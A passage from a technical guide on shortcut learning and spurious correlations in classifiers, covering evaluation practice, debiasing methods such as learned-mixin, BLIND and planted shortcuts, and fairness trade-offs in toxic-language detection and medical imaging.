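The best ordinary run beat the worst product-of-experts run by more than five points, so comparing single runs could easily give the wrong order. From the eight runs, we calculate that product of experts gained an average of 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 9 points. The learned-mixin's average gain of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

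If the standard deviation is 3 points, you need about 17 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, and about six runs of each for a difference of 6 points. Some models vary less between runs. Clark and colleagues' recurrent network had a standard deviation of only 0.39 points after ordinary training, so a three-point gain with that network is much stronger evidence than the same gain with BERT.

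### Choosing settings without shifted data

Most methods have settings to choose, and choosing them on in-distribution validation data favours those that leave the model using the cue. Researchers often solve this by labelling the cue in the validation set. Just Train Twice and *ProME*, for example, train without group labels but use them to select the model.

A few group labels may not be enough for a reliable test. When Delzer and Bender used the imperfect group labels from their heatmap clusters, most methods did worse, as expected, but group DRO's average accuracy over groups rose from 61.3% to 64.2% on one dataset and from 56.3% to 59.6% on another. They suspect such improvements occur because the validation groups are tiny.

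Other methods estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. It measured how well each method's scores ranked the models by true accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For three datasets with a known cue, it used only the worst group as the test set.

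| Test data | Average correlation over ten methods |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial image corruption | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds | 0.06 |
| CelebA | 0.04 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | −0.25 |

One confidence-based method scored 0.83 on Waterbirds but −0.75 on CheXpert. Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. An ordinary model confidently classifies blond men as not blond, so its confidence does not help detect the error. The methods did not fail in this way when the researchers divided another image collection by category, without a strong spurious correlation.

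Fixing the settings in advance avoids the problem but can put some methods at a disadvantage. Alavi used the last epoch and the same optimiser for every method, and Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 49.8% on CelebA, against 81.1% in Zhao and Zhang's comparison. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but a gap this large shows that a single published score is a poor guide to how a method will perform elsewhere.

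If the hospital can label a small sample of scans from where the model will be used, it should choose the settings on one half and test on the other. Otherwise, it should report results for a range of settings.

### When there are several cues

Removing one cue can make a model do worse when another cue misleads it. Suppose the patient's ward in the scanner example also predicts the label, with a factor of 3. On a diseased scan with a lesion, no tag and a ward that points to disease, the model's odds of disease are 4 × 3 / 9 = 4/3, so it is right. If the hospital removes only the ward's influence, the ward no longer offsets the effect of the missing tag, so the odds fall to 4/9 and the model is wrong.

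Even in the worst case, when the tag and the ward are both misleading, the odds improve from 4/27 to 4/9. For a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that removing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower the accuracy of particular groups.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) named this effect after the arcade game. In its UrbanCars training images, each of the two cues matches the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points accuracy changes from its in-distribution level when one or both cues are unusual.

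| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both cues labelled | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

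With only the background labelled, group DRO lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object was unusual. Worst-group accuracy would hide this drop, because accuracy on images where both cues were unusual rose from 28.4% to 39.5%.

Just Train Twice depends on which cue the first model has learned. After one epoch, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The first model's errors therefore reveal different cues depending on when training stops.

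Some methods did slightly better when the labelled cue was unusual. Separate scores for each background, for example, gave a change of +2.2 points. This is partly because the in-distribution average includes images with an unusual object. The difference from images where both cues are usual is only about one point, so there is little sign that the model reversed the cue.

Large pretrained models also relied on spurious cues. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network from 76.1% to 49.4%. Several models pretrained on larger collections relied less on the watermark but more on the background.

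Alavi's tests on real photographs showed smaller effects. The background and a watermark were cues for the type of bird. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. With eight artificial cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

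### What ordinary training has already learned

Refitting the last layer on balanced data, as in DFR, also helps show whether a failing model has learned the signal at all. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare the features that different training methods produce.

Refitting the last layer raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%, while a network trained with group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all six image and text datasets tested, robust training methods were at most one or two points better than ordinary training after refitting, so they had mostly improved how the network weighted its features rather than the features themselves. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that the signal could be read even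 from networks with 0% worst-group accuracy. In the networks that *Complexity Matters* (2024) studied, refitting worked by reducing the weight of neurons carrying the cue relative to those carrying the signal.

Pretraining accounts for much of the performance on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, without training the other layers on Waterbirds, and still reached 88.2%. They therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features. Networks that started from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images.

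Alavi found a similar contrast between two classifiers. For a pretrained bird classifier, refitting only the last layer on images with randomised cues gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For the cat-and-dog classifier trained from scratch on images with four cues, the same refit gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network.

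*Freeze then Train* (2022) suggests that ordinary training learns the signal well only if the signal is much less noisy than the cue. In the scanner example, the lesion is noisier than the tag, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its network has learned the lesion. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that refitting on medical data could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious cues.

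### Acceptance checklist

1. Before training, write down the suspected cues, the settings to compare and the accuracy that the signal alone should allow.
2. Train at least five times with different random seeds, and more if the expected gain is small. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the lowest run.
3. Measure accuracy with the cue as in training, randomised and reversed. Reject a model whose accuracy rises clearly when the cue is reversed.
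4. Report the size and accuracy of every group, including groups where only one of several cues misleads. Aim for at least 100 examples in each.
5. Change only the cue in paired inputs, and compare the change in log-odds with that from placebo edits.
6. If editing is impossible, compare agreement with the bias-only model to the agreement expected from the two accuracies.
7. If the model fails, refit its last layer on balanced data before deciding to retrain the whole network.
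8. Run a probe if others will reuse the representation.
9. Make the final decision on labelled data from the place of use that played no part in choosing the settings.

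## Whether removing the cue makes decisions fairer

When a spurious cue reveals a person's race, sex or dialect, a model that relies on it can treat groups differently. Removing the cue may narrow the difference. How much it does so depends on the fairness measure, how common the outcome is in each group, and whether the labels are correct.

### Three fairness measures

Most tests compare a classifier's decisions or scores between groups in one of three ways:

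- Equal selection rates: the classifier flags the same share of each group. Other names are statistical parity, demographic parity and independence.
- Equal error rates: among people who have the condition, the classifier flags the same share of each group, and likewise among people who do not have it. Other names are equalised odds and separation. "Equal opportunity" asks for only one of the two.
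- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 80%, 80% have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

Veitch and colleagues' two conditions correspond to two of these measures. Selection rates are equal across groups when predictions are independent of the group cue overall, and error rates are equal when predictions are independent of it among examples with the same label.

Suppose a hospital examines 1,000 patients from each of two groups. The disease affects 500 patients in group A and 200 in group B. As before, a lesion appears on 80% of diseased scans and 20% of healthy ones. The classifier flags every scan with a lesion and does not use the patient's group.

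| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Diseased patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Flagged patients who are diseased | 80% | 50% |

The two groups have equal error rates but different selection rates, and a patient with a lesion has an 80% chance of disease in one group and a 50% chance in the other. If the lesion showed on only 60% of diseased scans in group B, the classifier would miss twice as many of that group's diseased patients, and the groups would differ on all three measures.

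The hospital could calibrate the scores within each group. A scan with a lesion would then score 80% in group A and 50% in group B, and a scan without one would score 20% and 6%. But the average score of a diseased patient would be 68% in group A and 41% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores calibrated within groups can have the same average in both groups for diseased patients, and also for healthy patients, only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. The theorem holds for any method of computing the scores, including one that doesn't use the patient's group as an input.

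Dividing out the group cue favours equal error rates over accurate risk scores. The odds of disease are 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B. For patients with a lesion, the odds are 4 in group A and 1 in group B. Dividing these by the group odds gives 4 in both groups, so every patient with a lesion scores 80%. Diseased patients now have the same average score in both groups, but the score overstates the risk in group B, where only half the patients with a lesion are ill.

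In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) describe shortcut learning as a result of calibrating each group to its own rate of disease in the training data. When the cue is strong, the model starts from very different estimates of disease for each group. They adjust a trained model's scores as if the disease were equally common in every group. They tested this on collapsed lungs, with chest tubes as the cue. Before the adjustment, the AUC was 0.995 on test images that matched the training association between tubes and collapsed lungs, and 0.23 on images that conflicted with it. Afterwards, it was 0.73 on both. The adjustment requires knowing at prediction time whether the image shows a tube, so applying it to race or sex would mean using the patient's race or sex in the decision.

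Deleting a group attribute from the input does not stop a classifier from using it, because the classifier can reconstruct it from the remaining features. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that many features, each only slightly correlated with a group, can together identify it accurately. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can also create new bias.

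### When the labels are biased

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as systematic labelling errors that differ between groups. These errors can make all three measures fail even when the true rates are equal.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, with 200 abusive posts in each. A harmless expression appears in 240 of the 800 other posts in dialect A and 40 of the 800 in dialect B. Annotators mistake the expression for abuse but label everything else correctly. A classifier that does not receive the dialect as an input and reproduces these labels perfectly will flag 44% of posts in dialect A and 24% in dialect B. It will wrongly flag 30% of the harmless posts in A and 5% in B. Only 45% of the posts it flags in A are actually abusive, compared with 83% in B.

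Testing against the annotators' labels would show no errors in either dialect. Splitting the posterior does not help either, because the formula describes the recorded label rather than the true one. A bias-only model built on dialect gives a 44% or 24% chance of a toxic label, depending on the dialect. The full posterior for a post with the expression is 100%, and it stays at 100% after dividing out either figure. The expression also predicts the recorded label equally well in both dialects, so a method that selects stable features will keep it as part of the signal.

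A bias-only model built on the expression itself could fix this classifier. It would predict the label of the affected posts perfectly, so the main model would learn only from the other posts, whose labels are right. But someone would first have to know that the annotators were wrong about this expression. The fixed classifier would also seem to make 280 new mistakes when measured against the recorded labels.

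When experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative, the model found fewer of that group's true positives. These label errors affected fairness considerably more than having too few examples from the group did. Fairness constraints can make the problem worse because they also rely on the labels. *GFLC* (2025) cites earlier work in which label noise made some fairness-aware algorithms more biased than ordinary ones.

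### Debiasing a toxic-language detector

Toxic-language detection has this problem. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The annotators' views contributed, as those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

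In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods developed for natural language inference would help debias toxic language detection. They used 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labeled toxic. The annotators had read each tweet without its conversation or its author's profile. The main model was RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

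The first of the two approaches they tried was Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin, with bias-only models for two kinds of cue. One model counted words from a list of swear words, slurs and mentions of minority groups. The other received only the probabilities that a tweet was in each of four dialect categories, estimated by a detector trained on tweets and their locations.

The second approach was to filter the data without specifying a cue to remove, keeping a third of the training set. One filter, AFLite, discards examples that simple classifiers usually get right. Another, DataMaps, sorts examples into easy, ambiguous and hard subsets by how confident the main model is in the correct label during training and how much that confidence varies.

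The table gives results for the word cues, as percentages. The last two columns show how often the model flagged non-toxic tweets as toxic when they contained swear words or neutral mentions of minority groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

| Training | Accuracy | Swear words, wrongly flagged | Group mentions, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.21 | 64.72 | 10.24 |
| Learned-mixin, swear words as cue | 89.65 | 43.74 | 13.99 |
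| Learned-mixin, whole word list as cue | 90.44 | 44.55 | 11.15 |
| Random third of the data | 94.07 | 67.15 | 9.33 |
| DataMaps, hard third | 94.50 | 61.95 | 6.26 |
| DataMaps, easy third | 94.00 | 60.33 | 5.92 |

The learned-mixin greatly reduced false alarms about swearing, but it lowered accuracy by about four points and slightly increased false alarms about minority groups. The listed words correlated more strongly with toxicity in the easy subset than in the full data, yet the model trained on that subset raised fewer false alarms. Measuring the correlation in a filtered dataset therefore cannot replace testing the model.

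Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 3,000 handwritten sentences, of which the toxic ones rarely contained swear words. The learned-mixin did better than ordinary training on these sentences and filtering did not, but every model was poor at recognising toxicity without obviously toxic words.

Dialect was harder to deal with. The next table gives each model's false-positive rate on tweets in African American English, then the share of tweets it flagged in a separate sample of 12,000. The users who wrote the second sample had reported their race in a survey, but nobody had labelled their tweets for toxicity.

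| Training | African American English, wrongly flagged | White authors, flagged | African American authors, flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84 | 7.24 | 12.61 | 1.74 |
| Learned-mixin, dialect as cue | 16.07 | 7.50 | 12.55 | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.67 | 8.28 | 13.24 | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 16.84 | 7.32 | 11.64 | 1.59 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 15.99 | 6.75 | 12.17 | 1.80 |
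| DataMaps, hard third | 13.71 | 6.36 | 11.67 | 1.84 |
| DataMaps, easy third | 19.46 | 8.46 | 16.30 | 1.94 |
| Relabelled data | 12.69 | 6.93 | 10.60 | 1.53 |

The learned-mixin lowered the false-positive rate by less than one percentage point. Training on the hard subset lowered it by three points but reduced flagging of white authors proportionally more, so the ratio between the groups rose. Training on a random third of the data did about as well on the ratio as AFLite, which suggests that small differences in the last column mean little. The comparison by author also assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

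The last row comes from changing labels instead of the training method. Zhou and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. They changed a tweet's toxic label if a classifier judged its translation harmless, which affected 954 of the 8,260 tweets labeled toxic in the dialect, or 12%. An ordinary model trained on the new labels had the lowest false-positive rate and the smallest gap between authors.

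Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average. The team warns against using the procedure in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and can produce toxic text. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators.

The false-positive rates are only as reliable as the test labels. If annotators wrongly labelled a tweet toxic, a model that flags it is scored as correct. The true false-positive rate may therefore be higher than the table shows, and a model that stops repeating the annotators' errors loses measured accuracy.

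The same problem affects the preference data behind reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language texts than on White Mainstream English ones. The models also frequently gave African American Language texts lower scores and steered conversations towards White Mainstream English, even when the user wrote in African American Language.

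### BLIND: debiasing without group labels

Datasets often don't record which group each person belongs to. For such cases, *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) trains a second classifier, the success detector, to predict from the main model's internal representation whether the main model will get an example right. The detector never receives the task's labels. Orgad and Belinkov reason that if it can still predict success or failure, the main model probably relied on something simple.

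The loss is Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' debiased focal loss, except that p in the weight (1 − p)^γ is the probability the detector gives to the actual outcome, success or failure. Orgad and Belinkov also tested a version for data with group labels, in which the detector predicts race or gender instead of success.

One task was to predict sentiment from 100,000 tweets, with dialect standing in for race. The other was to predict occupation from about 400,000 biographies, with people grouped by gender. In both test sets, each label had equal numbers from each group. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent and the gap in true-positive rate between groups in percentage points, both averaged over five runs. When a task has several labels, the gap is the root mean square across them.

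| Training | Use of group labels | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, gap | Occupation, accuracy | Occupation, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 77.9 | 26.7 | 86.4 | 13.6 |
| BLIND | None | 76.1 | 24.0 | 82.6 | 13.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 76.7 | 19.4 | 84.6 | 13.6 |
| Group detector | Training | 76.2 | 12.4 | 83.4 | 12.2 |

BLIND narrowed the gap by about a tenth on the sentiment task. It didn't narrow the gap on the occupation task, but it did improve other measures there. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.81 to 0.69, and a measure related to calibration within groups, ideally zero, fell from 1.56 to 1.10. With DeBERTa, another pretrained model, BLIND narrowed the sentiment gap from 27.0 to 24.3 points without losing accuracy.

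The method seems to work mainly by giving less weight to easy examples. The success detector favoured the right answer for about 95% of the examples the main model classified correctly, but for only 22% to 33% of those it got wrong. Probes found less information about race and gender in the representation as γ increased. Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite when the bias-only model targeted a named cue.

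A detector that picks up the signal as well as the cue would remove both. In the original scanner example, suppose the main model follows the tag and the detector can detect both the tag and the lesion. With γ = 1, the 360 diseased scans with both features get a weight of 10/370 each, and the 10 healthy ones get 360/370 each, so the two labels have the same total weight. The same happens for every other combination of tag and lesion, so the model can learn nothing more from either feature.

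Orgad and Belinkov chose their settings without group labels, taking the strongest ones that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy. They still advise collecting a small validation set with group labels, because without one a user may wrongly assume that the bias is gone.

### Planting a shortcut to absorb the cue

If the training data include group labels, a model can get the group's contribution from a source that someone later switches off. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, do this for photographs of faces:

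1. During training, attach an extra vector to each image's internal features, for instance all zeros for women and all ones for men.
2. Train the classifier on the image features and the extra vector together.
3. At prediction time, give every image the average of the two vectors, here 0.5 throughout.

Because of the last step, nobody needs to know which group a new image belongs to. If the scanner tag marked a group of patients, the planted vector would ideally supply the factor of 9 or 1/9, and the image features would supply the lesion's factor of 4. The average vector would then contribute a factor of 1.

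The ordinary loss doesn't guarantee this division, because the model can get the group from either the image or the vector. On CelebA, with gender as the cue, the simple version reduced the gap in error rates from 40.8 to 10.1 points for recognising blond hair, but only from 26.2 to 24.1 for attractiveness. Switching the planted vector changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.26 in the first task and 0.01 in the second, so the attractiveness model hardly used the vector.

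The full method therefore trains the vectors as well, alternating ordinary training with steps that adjust the vectors and the classifier's final part to increase the vectors' influence on the correct label. The table gives averages over four CelebA tasks with gender or age as the cue. Balanced accuracy is measured on a test set with equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and group.

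| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.01 | 79.74 | 24.72 |
| Separate scores for each group | 85.63 | 83.26 | 11.48 |
| FSCL, a contrastive method | 84.78 | 81.92 | 6.18 |
| Planted shortcut | 85.86 | 85.23 | 4.19 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the classifier had to recognise gender, and ethnicity was the spurious cue. The gap fell from 15.70 to 0.96 points, and balanced accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.1%.

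These gains are much larger than BLIND's, but the method used group labels, which BLIND does not need. It also relies on the task labels being correct. For attractiveness, the gap fell to 5.2 points when measured against annotators' opinions. If the annotators judged men and women by different standards, the trained model may still do so.

### Race, sex and age in medical images

*Reading Race* (2021) found that ordinary networks can learn to predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, even cropped or noisy ones, although clinical experts cannot. A radiologist looking at the same images therefore could not tell whether a diagnostic model was using race.

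A model can encode race without using it, and age or sex may be medically relevant. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, count an attribute as a shortcut only if its use worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test has four steps:

1. Add a second output to the diagnostic model that predicts the attribute, such as age.
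2. Train many copies. In some, the second output's gradient strengthens the information about age in the shared layers, and in others it weakens it.
3. Measure how accurately a new classifier can read age from each copy, and how much the error rates vary with age.
4. Check whether the copies that encode age more strongly are also less fair.

For fluid around the lungs, the researchers trained 125 copies of the model. Patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without, and the link between encoding age and unfairness was weak but significant (a correlation of magnitude 0.22). When the researchers removed images to widen the age difference to 11 years, the magnitude rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation disappeared, and the models were fairer without losing accuracy.

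How strongly a model encoded age was, alone, a poor guide to how much its error rates varied with age. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on data with the widened difference.

The test also showed that models used race as a shortcut when detecting an enlarged heart, and some of the alternative models were fairer and just as accurate. For acne, the model missed more cases in older patients, but encoding age more strongly did not make it significantly less fair. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes for the disparity, such as a condition looking different in different groups, or poorer labels or images for some groups. The evidence against a shortcut for acne is not strong, since the correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the significant correlation of 0.22 for fluid.

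### Whether fairness survives at a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Error rates for ordinary models differed by up to 30% between age groups, and models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. Group DRO and adversarial removal of group information could close the gaps on the Boston data while keeping a similar AUC.

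But for the label "no finding", which means an apparently healthy scan, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect this conflict when disease rates differ between groups.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other institutions, comparing fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the correlation was positive but weak. But for the combination of age and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.98.

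Moving a model to a new hospital can affect its performance for one group more than another. One model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between the sexes there. In Boston, the rate at which it declared ill patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

When the new hospital's data are unavailable, choosing the model whose representation holds the least demographic information is better than choosing the one that is fairest at the original hospital. Across 42 test settings, this approach led to smaller fairness gaps at the new sites. Adversarial removal was the best training method on this criterion. Only two of the six datasets recorded race, so the evidence about race at new sites comes from a single outside source.

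Large pretrained models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one with board-certified radiologists on chest X-rays. The model had consistently larger gaps between groups and more often missed disease in women, younger patients and Black patients.

Researchers have more recently disputed how much of this comes from shortcuts. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one patient attribute at a time from the representations of six pretrained models and refitted a linear classifier. A probe could predict sex with an AUC of 0.94 and race with 0.83, but removing either lowered diagnostic AUC by less than 0.002. The probe predicted heart failure less well, with an AUC of 0.77, yet removing it lowered diagnostic AUC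 by 0.018.

Removing information about heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.026 without narrowing the gaps between sexes or age groups. However, the removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race afterwards, so the results do not rule out a more complicated shortcut.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) points to the decision threshold, the score above which a hospital treats a scan as positive. AUC did not differ significantly between race groups within either of two hospitals in any of 117 chest X-ray models. But at a shared threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy scans, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6.

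The paper suggests checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Separate thresholds can equalise one type of error across groups without changing the model, but the hospital would then have to use race in its decisions.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Removing a group cue mainly helps when the model uses the group as a shortcut. Other causes of unfairness call for different remedies.

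| Cause | Effect of removing the group cue | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the group as a shortcut | Usually narrows gaps in error rates on data like the training set | Balanced training data or one of the debiasing methods |
| The condition is more common in one group | Can equalise error rates but worsens calibration | Choose the fairness measure first, then examine the thresholds |
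| Annotators made more errors about one group | Little or none | New labels from people who know the group or its dialect |
| The signal is harder to detect in one group | None | More examples or better images from that group |
| The new site's data differ more for one group | Unpredictable | Tests by group at the new site, repeated over time |
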